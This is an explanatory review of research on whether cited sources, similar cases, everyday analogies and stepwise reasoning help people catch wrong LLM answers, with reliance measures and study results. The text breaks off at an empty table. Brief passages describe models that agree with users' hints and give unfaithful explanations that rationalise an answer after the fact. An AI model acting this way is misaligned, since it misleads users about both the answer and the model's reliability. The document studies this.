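# Analogies, Cited Sources and Stepwise Reasoning: Which Explanations Help People Judge Whether an AI Answer Is Correct

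## The formats of explanation and how judgement is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rarely give only an answer. They add supporting details to factual answers and show the working for calculations, and many products also attach links or passages from documents. All of these are explanations in the everyday sense, meaning material that accompanies an answer and gives reasons to think it is correct.

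An LLM's answers, and the reasons it gives for them, can be confabulations (also known as hallucinations), which are fluent, plausible statements that are false or lack support. Readers therefore have to decide whether to adopt an answer, and researchers call adopting it reliance. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, rejecting a right one is underreliance, and accepting right answers while rejecting wrong ones is appropriate reliance. Designers hope that explanations encourage appropriate reliance. Whether they do depends on the explanation's format and, to a degree that is easy to miss, on what the experimenter measures.

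### One wrong answer in five formats

One question in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The correct answer is no, because echidnas also lay eggs, but some participants saw a model answer of "yes". The table shows that wrong answer in each explanation format discussed here, with wording made up for illustration.

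| Format | What accompanies the answer "Yes" |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Source-based | A link to an encyclopaedia entry, with this passage: "Monotremes are mammals that lay eggs. The living species are the platypus and the echidnas." |
| Similar case | An earlier question from a database, "Do whales lay eggs?", with its answer: "No, whales are mammals and bear live young." |
| Everyday analogy | "The platypus is like the one left-handed player in a team. Everybody else plays the usual way." |
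| Stepwise | "1. Egg-laying mammals form a group, the monotremes. 2. The platypus is the only living monotreme. 3. So every other mammal bears live young." |

With no explanation, readers can judge the answer only by what they already know. The cited source gives them a document that exists independently of the model, so they can check whether it is genuine and whether it supports the answer. In this example the source contradicts the answer, and someone who knows no zoology can see that by reading two sentences. Readers who notice the link but don't read the source will miss the contradiction, and may take the link itself as support.

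The similar case gives the reader a second question with a known answer. The reader can check whether that answer is true and whether the two questions are alike in the respect that matters. The whale case is true but has no bearing on whether a second exception exists. If the database had returned a question about echidnas, the reader would have seen at once that the AI's answer was wrong. How much this format helps therefore depends heavily on which case the system retrieves.

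The everyday analogy contains no zoological information. It makes it easy to see that the claim allows only one exception, but only someone who already knows about echidnas can tell that the comparison fails.

Steps divide the answer into claims small enough to examine one at a time, and here the mistake is in step two. But the chain contains no evidence against that step, so the reader must already know that the step is wrong or look it up. A reader can catch one kind of error, a contradiction, from the text alone. The real explanation that Kim and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT for the wrong "yes" contradicted itself by later mentioning echidnas as another mammal that does not bear live young.

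Products often mix these formats. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model fetches documents and then answers from them, and the same retrieval step can supply both the passages and the past cases shown on screen. Terms also vary. Kim and colleagues treat sources separately and use "explanation" only for the written supporting details.

### Two meanings of "analogical explanation"

The word "analogical" is more confusing, because two lines of research use it for different things. *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for customer support staff and matches its features to seven types of human reasoning. The "factual" feature shows references and source passages, the "deductive" feature shows a chain of thought (the model's written intermediate steps), and the "analogical"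 feature shows the most similar cases retrieved from the support database. Other researchers call this last format example-based or case-based explanation.

*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) uses "analogy" in a different sense, to mean mapping the structure of an unfamiliar domain onto one the reader already knows. In its example, an AI finds "cribriform and fused glands" in a prostate biopsy, a tissue pattern that lay readers cannot be expected to recognise, and concludes that the patient has cancer. The analogy compares this with recognising a unicorn by its horn. The comparison presents the gland pattern as conclusive evidence of cancer, just as a horn is conclusive evidence of a unicorn.

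The two formats differ in the evidence they add. A similar case is another example from the same domain with a known outcome, so it can support or contradict the model's answer. An everyday analogy such as the unicorn contains no information about this patient or any other. It makes a claim easier to understand, whether or not the claim is true. Experimental results for one format therefore don't show whether the other helps people catch errors.

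### Why the answer is right, and how the model reached it

An explanation can cover why an answer is correct or why the model gave it. Kim and colleagues define explanation in the first sense and make no assumption about the second. Reinhard and colleagues present the chain of thought as a view of how the system arrived at its response. This is a stronger claim, and the displayed text may not reflect the actual process.

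Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how well it reflects the way the model reached its answer. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable it seems to a reader, and utility is whether it helps that reader do something, such as decide correctly. An explanation can have any of these without the others. Some systems choose an answer first and then write an explanation, so the explanation did not produce the answer. Writing the steps first does not guarantee faithfulness either, because Sun notes that a coherent chain of thought may still rationalise an answer after the fact.

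An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Kim and colleagues, for example, asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, once with the right answer filled in and once with the wrong one. The resulting texts could not show how a model had arrived at its answer, because the experimenters had fixed the answer beforehand. Readers could still check the texts against the facts. They could spot the mistake from the stray sentence about echidnas, whether or not echidnas played any part in the model's computation.

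An unfaithful explanation can mislead users about the model even when the answer is correct. Suppose a user types "I'm fairly sure it's no", and the model answers "no" because it tends to agree with users, then adds some accurate zoology. The answer and the reasons are both correct, so the user is right to accept the answer. But the user may also conclude that the model is reliable on zoology and trust it on the next question, where there is no hint to follow. Researchers test for unfaithfulness by planting such a hint and checking whether the displayed reasoning mentions it when it changes the answer. Sun worries that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide the ways in which a model fails. Faithfulness therefore matters most to someone who is judging the system. To judge a single factual answer, a person needs the explanation to contain something true, checkable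 and relevant to that answer.

There is also no settled test of faithfulness. Some researchers alter the written steps and check whether the model's answer changes, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and run the same check. When Sun and co-workers trained models to do better on one such test, the models did not consistently improve on others, so a claim that a format is "faithful" means little unless the reader knows which test it passed.

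### Answering once, or answering twice

Experiments on reliance use one of two designs. In the answer-once design, which researchers call concurrent, participants see the question and the AI's answer together and respond once. Kim and colleagues used this design. Each participant answered eight two-option questions, of which the model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and received no feedback during the task.

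In the sequential design, participants answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adopted this design from older research on human advisers. Their participants read hotel reviews, judged whether each was genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that influenced the verdict. Without the first answer, researchers could not tell whether a participant who agreed with the AI had been persuaded by it or had thought so all along.

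Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point to two drawbacks of the sequential design. People may anchor on their first guess, and in many real situations nobody writes down an independent answer before looking at the AI's. The second drawback seems more serious for chatbots, which people mostly consult because they have no answer yet. Researchers have generally accepted these drawbacks. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used the sequential design and four used the answer-once design, with some using both.

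### The measures

The simplest measure is overall accuracy:

Overall accuracy = correct final answers ÷ all final answers

It is also the commonest, appearing in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Its weakness is that it mixes two different achievements, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, in proportions set by how often the AI happens to be right. Splitting it by the correctness of the AI's answer keeps them apart. For a question with two options the split looks like this:

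Accuracy when the AI is right = right AI answers accepted ÷ right AI answers shown

Accuracy when the AI is wrong = wrong AI answers rejected ÷ wrong AI answers shown

The agreement gap then puts discrimination into one number:

Agreement gap = share of right AI answers accepted − share of wrong AI answers accepted

The gap is zero for a person who accepts every answer, rejects every answer or decides by tossing a coin. It is best read alongside the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, because a person who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has the same gap as a person who accepts 40% and 10%. In medicine, for example, the first person could do more harm by accepting wrong answers, and the second by rejecting right ones.

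The sequential design allows two further measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced. Both look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

RSR (relative positive self-reliance) = right answers kept against the AI ÷ cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

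Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge scores 1 on each. They improve on two older measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) presents alongside them, which don't account for whether the AI was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

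An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. An AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. Working alone, a participant correctly answers 50 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. The participant then sees the AI's answers, once without an explanation and once with a persuasive one, and never changes an answer that already agrees with the AI.

| Measure | Bare answer | With explanation |
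|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 75% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 77.5% (62 of 80) | 88.8% (71 of 80) |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 35% (7 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) |
| Agreement gap | 12.5 points | 8.8 points |
| RAIR | 40% (12 of 30) | 70% (21 of 30) |
| RSR | 70% (7 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |

The explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only the first row. Yet the participant now catches four wrong answers instead of seven. Accuracy rose because the participant accepted the AI's answers more often, which helps as long as the AI is mostly right. If the AI had been right on only half the questions, the same rates of acceptance would have lowered overall accuracy from about 56% to about 54%.

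Schoeffer and colleagues work this out for the general case. Let p be the share of AI answers that are right and A the share that a person accepts. For someone with no ability at all to tell right from wrong answers, expected accuracy on two-option questions is

p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − A)

Suppose a person accepts answers without being able to tell which are correct, and is scored on the share they judge correctly. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, this person scores 50% by accepting half the answers, 58% by accepting 70% of them and 70% by accepting them all. Whenever the AI is right more than half the time, any format that makes people accept more answers will therefore look helpful on this measure.

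Real data show something similar. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect on how often people followed the advice was no different for right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR and RSR moved in opposite directions. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by between 0.3 and 32.9% compared with explanations that only marked influential features of the input, and they lowered RSR by between 1.0 and 24.6% compared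 with no explanation. The intervals are very wide, but the pattern matches the invented table.

RAIR and RSR have to be read together. In the hotel-review experiment, participants without explanations had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%, which means they switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They usually kept their own answer and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With highlighted words, participants switched 39% of the time when the advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, which looks more like discrimination. However, the rise in RAIR was only just significant, and the small fall in RSR is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a drop of about ten points.

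Both RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer, which matters especially for sources. Many people, asked about the platypus, would say "yes" on their own. If the AI also says "yes", but they open the cited page, find the echidnas and change their answer to "no", the explanation has worked as well as it can. Neither measure counts this result, because the person and the AI agreed at the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases on purpose because they consider them more about collaboration than reliance. Accuracy on wrong AI answers includes them, so it is the better guide to whether a format exposes errors on hard questions, where people and models are likely to share the same misconception.

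### Why ratings cannot stand in for these measures

Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 also asked participants to rate things like their confidence, their trust in the system and how useful they found it. These ratings are easy to collect and matter for whether people will use a product, but they are not enough to show that people judged answers correctly. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with a particular answer. As Schemmer and colleagues observe, someone can distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available, or trust an adviser and reject one piece of advice. A single trust score at the end of a session covers both right and wrong answers, so a participant who accepted every error could give the same high score as one who caught them all.

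The hotel-review data support this. RAIR was nine points higher with explanations, but average trust barely differed, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them. Anyone who looked only at trust would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

Ratings of individual answers could in principle do better, since a researcher can compare the ratings of right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' study allows this comparison. When the model gave a written explanation without sources, participants rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Their confidence in their own final answer averaged 5.26 when the model was right and 5.47 when it was wrong. Confidence was probably higher in the wrong cases because most people get these questions wrong unaided. The near-identical justification ratings are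 harder to explain by the choice of questions. Participants seem to have rated how well the text read as a justification, and a well-written case for a false answer reads about as well as one for a true answer.

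## The view that retrieved passages and similar cases help users catch errors

The argument for showing users retrieved passages and similar cases is that they do not come from the model that answered the question. The passage about echidnas could expose the wrong answer about the platypus for this reason. Somebody wrote the help article or closed the support ticket before the user asked the question, and its wording stays the same whatever the model answers.

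Suppose a customer with a prepaid phone plan asks a provider's chatbot whether the plan covers mobile data in other EU countries. The chatbot answers "Yes, at no extra charge", which is false. Few customers could tell this from the answer alone. But if the chatbot also displays a passage from the help pages, "Contract plans include EU roaming. Prepaid customers need to add a roaming package", anyone who reads it can reject the answer. A similar support case could also reveal the error, such as one in which a customer complained that a prepaid phone had no data in Spain and an agent solved the problem by adding the package.

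On this view, passages and cases help because comparing two texts is easier than knowing the answer. People who know little about the subject should therefore gain a lot. Consistent with this, *Augmentation through Generative AI* (Reinhard, 2024) reports a preliminary finding that novice customer service employees struggle to tell accurate AI advice from inaccurate advice without additional explanatory context. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

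Even when users read the retrieved text, comparing it with the answer helps them catch errors only if the text applies to their situation and does not contain the same mistake. Both conditions depend partly on how the system searches.

### How a RAG system finds passages and cases

A developer first cuts the documents into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a user types a question, the system makes a vector for the question too and scores it against the stored passages, commonly by cosine similarity:

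cosine similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the vector of the question, d is the vector of a passage, q · d is their dot product, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. The system ranks the passages by score and puts the best few (the top k) into the model's prompt along with the question, and the model then writes its answer. The interface only has to display those top-k passages or link to the pages they come from to produce a source-based explanation.

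Similar cases come from the same kind of search. With older machine-learning models, developers looked for the training examples nearest to the new input. The customer-support prototype of Reinhard and colleagues instead searches 191 entries that the researchers collected from a major mobile provider's public FAQs, help articles and forum posts. A system based on GPT-4 wrote the answers. Because passages and cases both come from this collection, a search that misses the rule about prepaid plans can easily leave it out of both.

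Cosine similarity is also a rough guide to relevance. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) report some distances between sentences from the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model, where 0 means identical. "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" were 0.38 apart. Two long news sentences about foreign logging and fishing companies were only 0.19 apart, although one also mentioned a scheme involving dolphins. These distances reflect overall resemblance, and a single decisive word may hardly affect them. In the roaming example, a contract customer's question could differ from the prepaid customer's only in the word that decides the answer.

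### A direct test on confabulated answers

Reinhard, Li, Fina and Leimeister tested the view directly in *Fact or Fiction* (2025), an online experiment in which 97 people tried to detect confabulations from a RAG-based system. Participants detected confabulations more accurately with either factual or analogical explanations than with none. Both types of explanation also required more time and mental effort.

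This result is especially relevant to designers deciding whether to add sources or cases, because the baseline was no explanation. However, the abstract gives only the direction of the effects, not their size, and its single measure, detection accuracy, does not separate confabulations caught from false alarms avoided. The abstract also does not define "analogical". The group uses that word for similar cases in its 2026 design paper, but it is unclear from the abstract what participants saw in 2025.

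### Earlier experiments with examples

Older studies provide the missing detail, although they concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers, rather than chatbots. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, participants saw four photographs of plates the AI had categorised as similar. For the other half, they saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The researchers call this second format deductive because the user reasons from general facts about ingredients to the particular plate.

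Participants did about equally well with the two formats when the AI was right, deciding correctly 78% of the time with the photographs and 81% with the ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, they decided correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. The agreement gap, which is how much more often participants agreed with the AI when it was right than when it was wrong, was therefore 41 points for the photographs and 29 points for the lists.

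One of the errors shows why pictures can work so well. The simulated AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, so the four plates it presented as similar were of fries. People could see the mistake by comparing them with the churros. Participants still preferred the ingredient lists by 63% to 37%, and they trusted the AI more when it gave lists, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 5 against 3.44 with pictures. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists too demanding to examine and accepted the recommendation to save effort.

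Examples also had a weakness, which appeared when 11 more participants thought aloud while doing the task. Many said the photographs made errors easier to identify, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when photographs were shown. Some did not notice that the plate differed from the four examples, and others decided it was similar enough.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared examples with feature highlights, which mark the parts of the input that most influenced the model, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*. Thirteen participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another 13 guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with a model's prediction. In the second round, half the questions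 came with highlights and half with examples. The examples were the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each shown with its true answer and the model's answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was wrong on six of the 16.

Participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks when they saw examples. They scored 61% on income and 64% on professions with highlights, and 61% and 60% on their own. The model was right on 62.5% of these questions, so people with examples did better than either the model or people alone. They could not have reached 71% by copying the nearest neighbour's true answer, which would have given them 63% on income and 60% on professions.

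In the combined published counts for both tasks, examples led to more correct final answers than highlights only when the model was wrong. When the model was right, participants gave the correct final answer in 114 of 130 decisions with each format. When it was wrong, they did so in 34 of 78 decisions with examples and 16 of 78 with highlights. Examples also helped more when the participant's initial answer and the model's answer were both wrong, a situation that RAIR and RSR do not cover. Participants reached the right answer in 10 of 40 such decisions with examples and 3 of 47 with highlights.

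The think-aloud recordings suggest some reasons. Highlighting a biography led people to scan the coloured words instead of reading the text. With examples, they could read the biography first and then compare it with the examples, and they sometimes learned something by doing so. One participant rejected the model's prediction of "teacher" because the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did both examples, which described professors.

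These results support the view less strongly than they first appear to. On the 78 questions where the model was wrong, participants were right on 38 when working alone and on 34 with the model's prediction and examples. Examples mostly prevented the harm that wrong predictions did in the highlights condition. Chen and colleagues had no condition with a bare prediction, so they could not test whether examples are better than no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues did have such a condition, and explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%, but they separated results for right and wrong recommendations only for the two explanation formats. Chen and colleagues also had few participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, and thinking aloud may make people examine explanations more carefully than they would at work.

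Other experiments count against this view. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples were less effective than feature-based explanations at supporting appropriate reliance, and note that such studies differ in their tasks and in the kind of example used. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* also found that RSR dropped with examples.

The work by Ramamurthy and colleagues is sometimes relevant to this debate because it uses the word "analogies", but it measures something else. They wanted to explain why a model scores two texts, or two patients, as similar. Their method searches a dataset for other pairs that stand in a comparable relation. For an input pair x, it picks k pairs z₁ to zₖ that make this total as small as possible:

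Σ (δ(zᵢ) − δ(x))² + λ₁ Σ G(zᵢ, x) − λ₂ Σ Σ δmin(zᵢ, zⱼ)²

The first term favours pairs whose members the model places about as far apart (δ) as those of the input pair. G measures how much the relation within a chosen pair differs from that within the input pair. The last term rewards variety through δmin, the distance between two chosen pairs. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

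In a 2022 study, 41 people, mostly from data science, engineering and business analytics, used explanations to predict whether a model would call two sentences similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Analogies and a detailed feature-based explanation both beat three alternatives and did not differ significantly from each other. But people can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict a simulated AI's decision, accuracy was 64% with both photographs and ingredient lists. Photographs had an advantage on wrong recommendations only when people had to make the decision themselves. The 2022 study supports using analogous pairs to help people understand a model, but leaves open whether they help people catch its mistakes.

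### Seven kinds of explanation in one prototype

In a 2026 design paper, Reinhard and colleagues examined how these formats work in a chatbot interface. They held two workshops with customer-service experts and reviewed 107 experiments on explainable AI. They derived seven features from this work and from theories of human reasoning. Eight experienced users of generative AI then tried a prototype while thinking aloud, in sessions of about 45 minutes.

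| Type of reasoning | What the prototype displays | How users reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | References and source passages | Wanted clickable links and clearer labels for internal and external sources |
| Causal | Phrases in colours that mark their importance | Liked the colours but did not understand the labels |
| Analogical | Nearest cases from the database | Found them cluttered and too long, with some misleading titles |
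| Transfactual (what if the input changed?) | Three related prompts to try | Found them too close to the original question |
| Counterfactual (what would change the answer?) | Missing information that would alter the response | Found them repetitive and hard to grasp |
| Probabilistic | A confidence score from 0 to 1 | Found the scores too high and asked where they came from |
| Deductive | A chain of thought | Liked the structure but found the steps vague |

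Users in these sessions responded better to sources than to similar cases. They saw the links as a way to verify an answer, and when a link led to a forum, they wanted a snippet of the text to help them judge it. *Un-trusting the Chat* (2025) describes a separate design workshop where experts also proposed colour-coded source references. One user asked what the similar cases were and had no time to look at them.

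The researchers did not test the features quantitatively, so none of this shows whether anyone caught an error. The food experiment is a reason for caution, since its participants preferred the format that led them to accept more wrong recommendations. The complaints about similar cases could still matter for accuracy, because a user who skips a long, badly titled case will not notice if it contradicts the answer.

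The prototype calculates its confidence score from cosine similarity, so the score mainly reflects how closely the retrieved text resembles the question. A false answer about prepaid roaming could get a high score if it was based on a similarly worded help article about contract plans. The same problem affects retrieval more generally.

Two of the eight users had their own rule for judging answers. They suspected that the original response was wrong if an alternative differed from it, and became more confident that it was right if the alternatives all agreed.

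### When similar cases repeat the error

Agreement is good evidence for an answer only to the extent that it would be missing if the answer were wrong. This can be roughly checked with data from Chen and colleagues, who recorded whether the model had been right about each of the two neighbours a participant saw. The table shows their counts summed over both tasks. The last two columns cover only decisions where the model was wrong about the question itself.

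| Model's record on the two neighbours | Decisions with a right AI answer | Decisions with a wrong AI answer | Person correct alone | Person correct with AI and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 93 | 33 | 13 of 33 | 9 of 33 |
| Right on one | 37 | 22 | 10 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Wrong on both | 0 | 23 | 15 of 23 | 20 of 23 |

When the model had made two mistakes on the similar cases shown with an answer, that answer was always wrong. Participants made good use of this warning, getting 20 of these 23 questions right, compared with 15 alone. Seeing no mistakes was much less informative, since this happened with 72% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. Seeing one mistake didn't help, because this happened with 28% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones.

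In the 55 decisions where the model was wrong but had been right about at least one neighbour, participants gave 14 correct answers, down from 23 when they decided alone. The counts are small, and the wrong prediction, rather than the examples, may explain some of the drop. Still, the pattern fits what the two users of the support prototype described. People are right to become suspicious when cases conflict with an answer, but they can easily treat a lack of conflict as stronger evidence for the answer than it is.

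A support chatbot may not give its users the warning that worked so well in Chen's study. Participants there saw what the model had predicted for each neighbour next to the true answer. A stored support case normally contains a question and the answer somebody gave, with no record of what the chatbot would have said. The user can therefore check whether the case agrees with the chatbot's answer, but not whether the chatbot tends to get similar questions wrong.

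Whether that agreement is informative depends on where the error came from. Sometimes the search finds the right help article, but the model still writes something the article does not support. Both formats are more likely to help in this situation, because the correct information is already on the screen. In the roaming example, the passage about prepaid customers and the case about the phone in Spain both contradict the answer.

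If the search went wrong, similar cases are likely to go wrong in the same way. Suppose most roaming questions in the database come from contract customers. The nearest cases will then come from contract customers who were correctly told that roaming was free. Every case is true and agrees with the chatbot, but the prepaid customer is misled. The 13 IT support agents and managers at the first workshop held by Reinhard and colleagues noticed this kind of problem when they checked ChatGPT's answers to technical questions. The correct steps depended on whether the customer was using a browser, an app or a mobile device, so several browser cases could make a browser solution look well supported to someone using a phone.

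Mistakes in the database are even harder to catch. If a forum post gives the wrong advice, the model may take its answer from that post, and the interface may then display the post as a source and as a similar case. The answer and the post will match because one was copied from the other. Alternative responses from the same model can likewise agree on a wrong answer, because an error learned in training can appear in all of them.

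Showing more cases does not solve this, because the nearest cases to a question are often near-duplicates of each other. Five tickets in which agents copied the same incorrect fix are little better evidence than one. The variety term that Ramamurthy and colleagues use suggests a partial remedy. In their example, a model scores two patients as similar. If other pairs with similar medical conditions get the same score even though the patients differ socially and economically, the conditions are the more likely reason for the score. A support system could similarly look for cases that match the question but differ in plan, device or date. The prepaid customer would then be more likely to see a case where roaming was free next to one where it was not, and to ask what made the difference.

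Developers could also give users some of the warning that helped Chen's participants by running the chatbot on stored questions with known answers and marking the cases it gets wrong. They would have to keep each answer out of the search while testing its question. They would also need verified answers, which a collection of forum posts does not provide.

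## The view that comparisons with familiar things help people without expertise

Comparing an answer with a help article only works if the reader understands both. A phone customer can follow a sentence about prepaid plans, but a patient whose biopsy shows "cribriform and fused glands" cannot tell whether this almost proves cancer or only weakly suggests it. Everyday analogies, such as the comparison with a unicorn's horn, are meant to make this clear to people without expertise.

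He, Balayn and colleagues (2022), in *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, argue that laypeople often need no more than the rough understanding a familiar comparison gives. They point to airline passengers, who decide whether to fly without understanding lift, drag or combustion engines. A lecture on these subjects would take effort to follow and might not help the passengers decide.

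The theory behind this view is structure mapping, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. People carry relations over from the familiar subject to the unfamiliar one, and the things themselves need not be alike. Glands look nothing like horns, but only the relation "is a sure sign of" has to match.

He and colleagues take three conditions from this literature. Each part on one side must match exactly one part on the other, the two sides must share relations, and those relations must form a connected system that lets the reader draw new conclusions. Readers also need to know the familiar side well. The unicorn comparison meets most of these conditions, but it contains only one relation, so a reader can infer little from it beyond the strength of the sign.

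Research on medical risk gives the view some support. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found that comparisons such as "as a car alarm is to theft" helped people solve medical problems. People who were good with numbers improved on the difficult problems, and those who were poor with numbers improved on the easy ones. Barilli and colleagues compared risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 with drawing a red ball from a jar, which made both risks seem smaller but didn't help people tell them apart. On a seven-point scale, the perceived size of the larger risk fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and that of the smaller one from 3.1 to 2.1. An analogy attached to an AI's answer could fail in the same way, by making people more or less willing to accept every answer.

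### Six hundred analogies from a crowd

For their 2022 paper, He and colleagues had 100 online workers write six analogies each. Half of the workers explained why an AI had classified a meal as high or low in calories, and the other half explained why it had recognised a room as, say, a bathroom. They filled in the blanks in one of six sentence templates, which ranged from "definitely a sign of" through "not sufficient to indicate" to "contradicts with". In one of the researchers' own examples, bread is not enough to show whether a meal is high in calories, just as a chair is not enough to show whether a room is a living room or a bedroom. Workers could not use words from the task itself, so those explaining meals had to draw comparisons with something other than food.

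Five experts with a basic knowledge of machine learning then rated 294 of the analogies. He and colleagues (2024) report 358 usable ratings. The experts judged the analogy true as written in 198 of them, true after swapping two of its terms in 49, and false in the remaining 111 (31%).

The true analogies scored well for familiarity (4.2 out of 5) and simplicity (4.1). They scored worse for how similar the relations were (3.0) and how well the parts corresponded (2.7), the qualities that matter most in structure mapping. The experts' ratings of helpfulness averaged 3.2 and correlated more strongly with simplicity (0.47) than with similarity of relations (0.37) or correspondence of parts (0.19). Since the same experts gave all the ratings, these correlations may partly reflect whether they liked an analogy in general.

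The experts also disagreed widely with each other. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, their agreement was 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.03 for familiarity. For example, one worker compared the rarity of lemon in high-calorie food with the irrelevance of hair for recognising a human, and the five experts rated the comparison's helpfulness at 1, 5, 5, 1 and 2. A designer who asks one or two colleagues to pick good analogies will therefore learn little about how other readers will judge them.

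### The skin-lesion experiment

In the 2024 paper, He and colleagues also tested whether analogies help people make decisions. They showed 280 online participants 14 photographs of skin lesions and asked whether each lesion was benign or malignant. Participants, most of whom knew nothing about skin cancer, first answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's verdict with or without an explanation. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 photographs. In a pilot study, 17 people without AI advice had averaged 59% correct.

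The AI was an image classifier rather than a chatbot. It looks for eight visual features that bear on the diagnosis, such as streaks, dots or a blue-whitish veil. For each feature it multiplies a score for the feature in this image, cᵢ, by a learned weight, wᵢ:

sᵢ = wᵢ × cᵢ

A positive result counts towards "malignant" and a negative one towards "benign". The researchers called a feature strong evidence if the size of sᵢ was at least 0.5 and moderate evidence if it was between 0.1 and 0.5, and left out anything smaller. They also renamed the features, for example changing "irregular streaks" to "streaks, type 1" because "irregular" would have given away which diagnosis the feature supports.

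Five groups of 53 to 62 people saw different explanations. The table gives a slightly reworded version of what each group saw for one feature when the AI's verdict was "benign".

| Group | Explanation shown with the verdict |
|---|---|
| Bare advice | None |
| Label | Absence of streaks (type 1): strong evidence |
| Plain statement | These streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence supports "benign" |
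| Statement plus analogy | The same statement, then "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird" |
| Analogy on demand | The same statement, with a button that reveals an analogy |

The next table gives the results. As before, RAIR is the rate at which people switch to correct advice, and RSR is the rate at which they reject wrong advice.

| Group | Overall accuracy | Accuracy after initial disagreement | RAIR | RSR |
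|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Label | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Plain statement | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Statement plus analogy | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Analogy on demand | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The plain statement raised RAIR to 0.70, but adding an analogy lowered it to 0.54. Accuracy after an initial disagreement also fell, from 0.65 to 0.51, and both differences were significant. The analogies therefore removed most of the benefit of the statements they were meant to clarify. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, and all of them were less accurate than the AI, which scored 71%.

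The plain statement was less successful than its RAIR suggests. According to the published results for each photograph, participants who at first disagreed with the AI would have been right about 73% of the time if they had always switched to its answer. The group with plain statements reached 65%, so it could have gained its advantage by switching more often.

The agreement gap can settle this, and although the paper does not report it, it follows from two published averages. Let R be the share of the 10 right AI answers that a group accepted and W the share of the four wrong ones. Because each question had only two options,

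14 × overall accuracy = 10R + 4(1 − W)

14 × share of final answers that agree with the AI = 10R + 4W

Solving the two equations for each group gives these figures:

| Group | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
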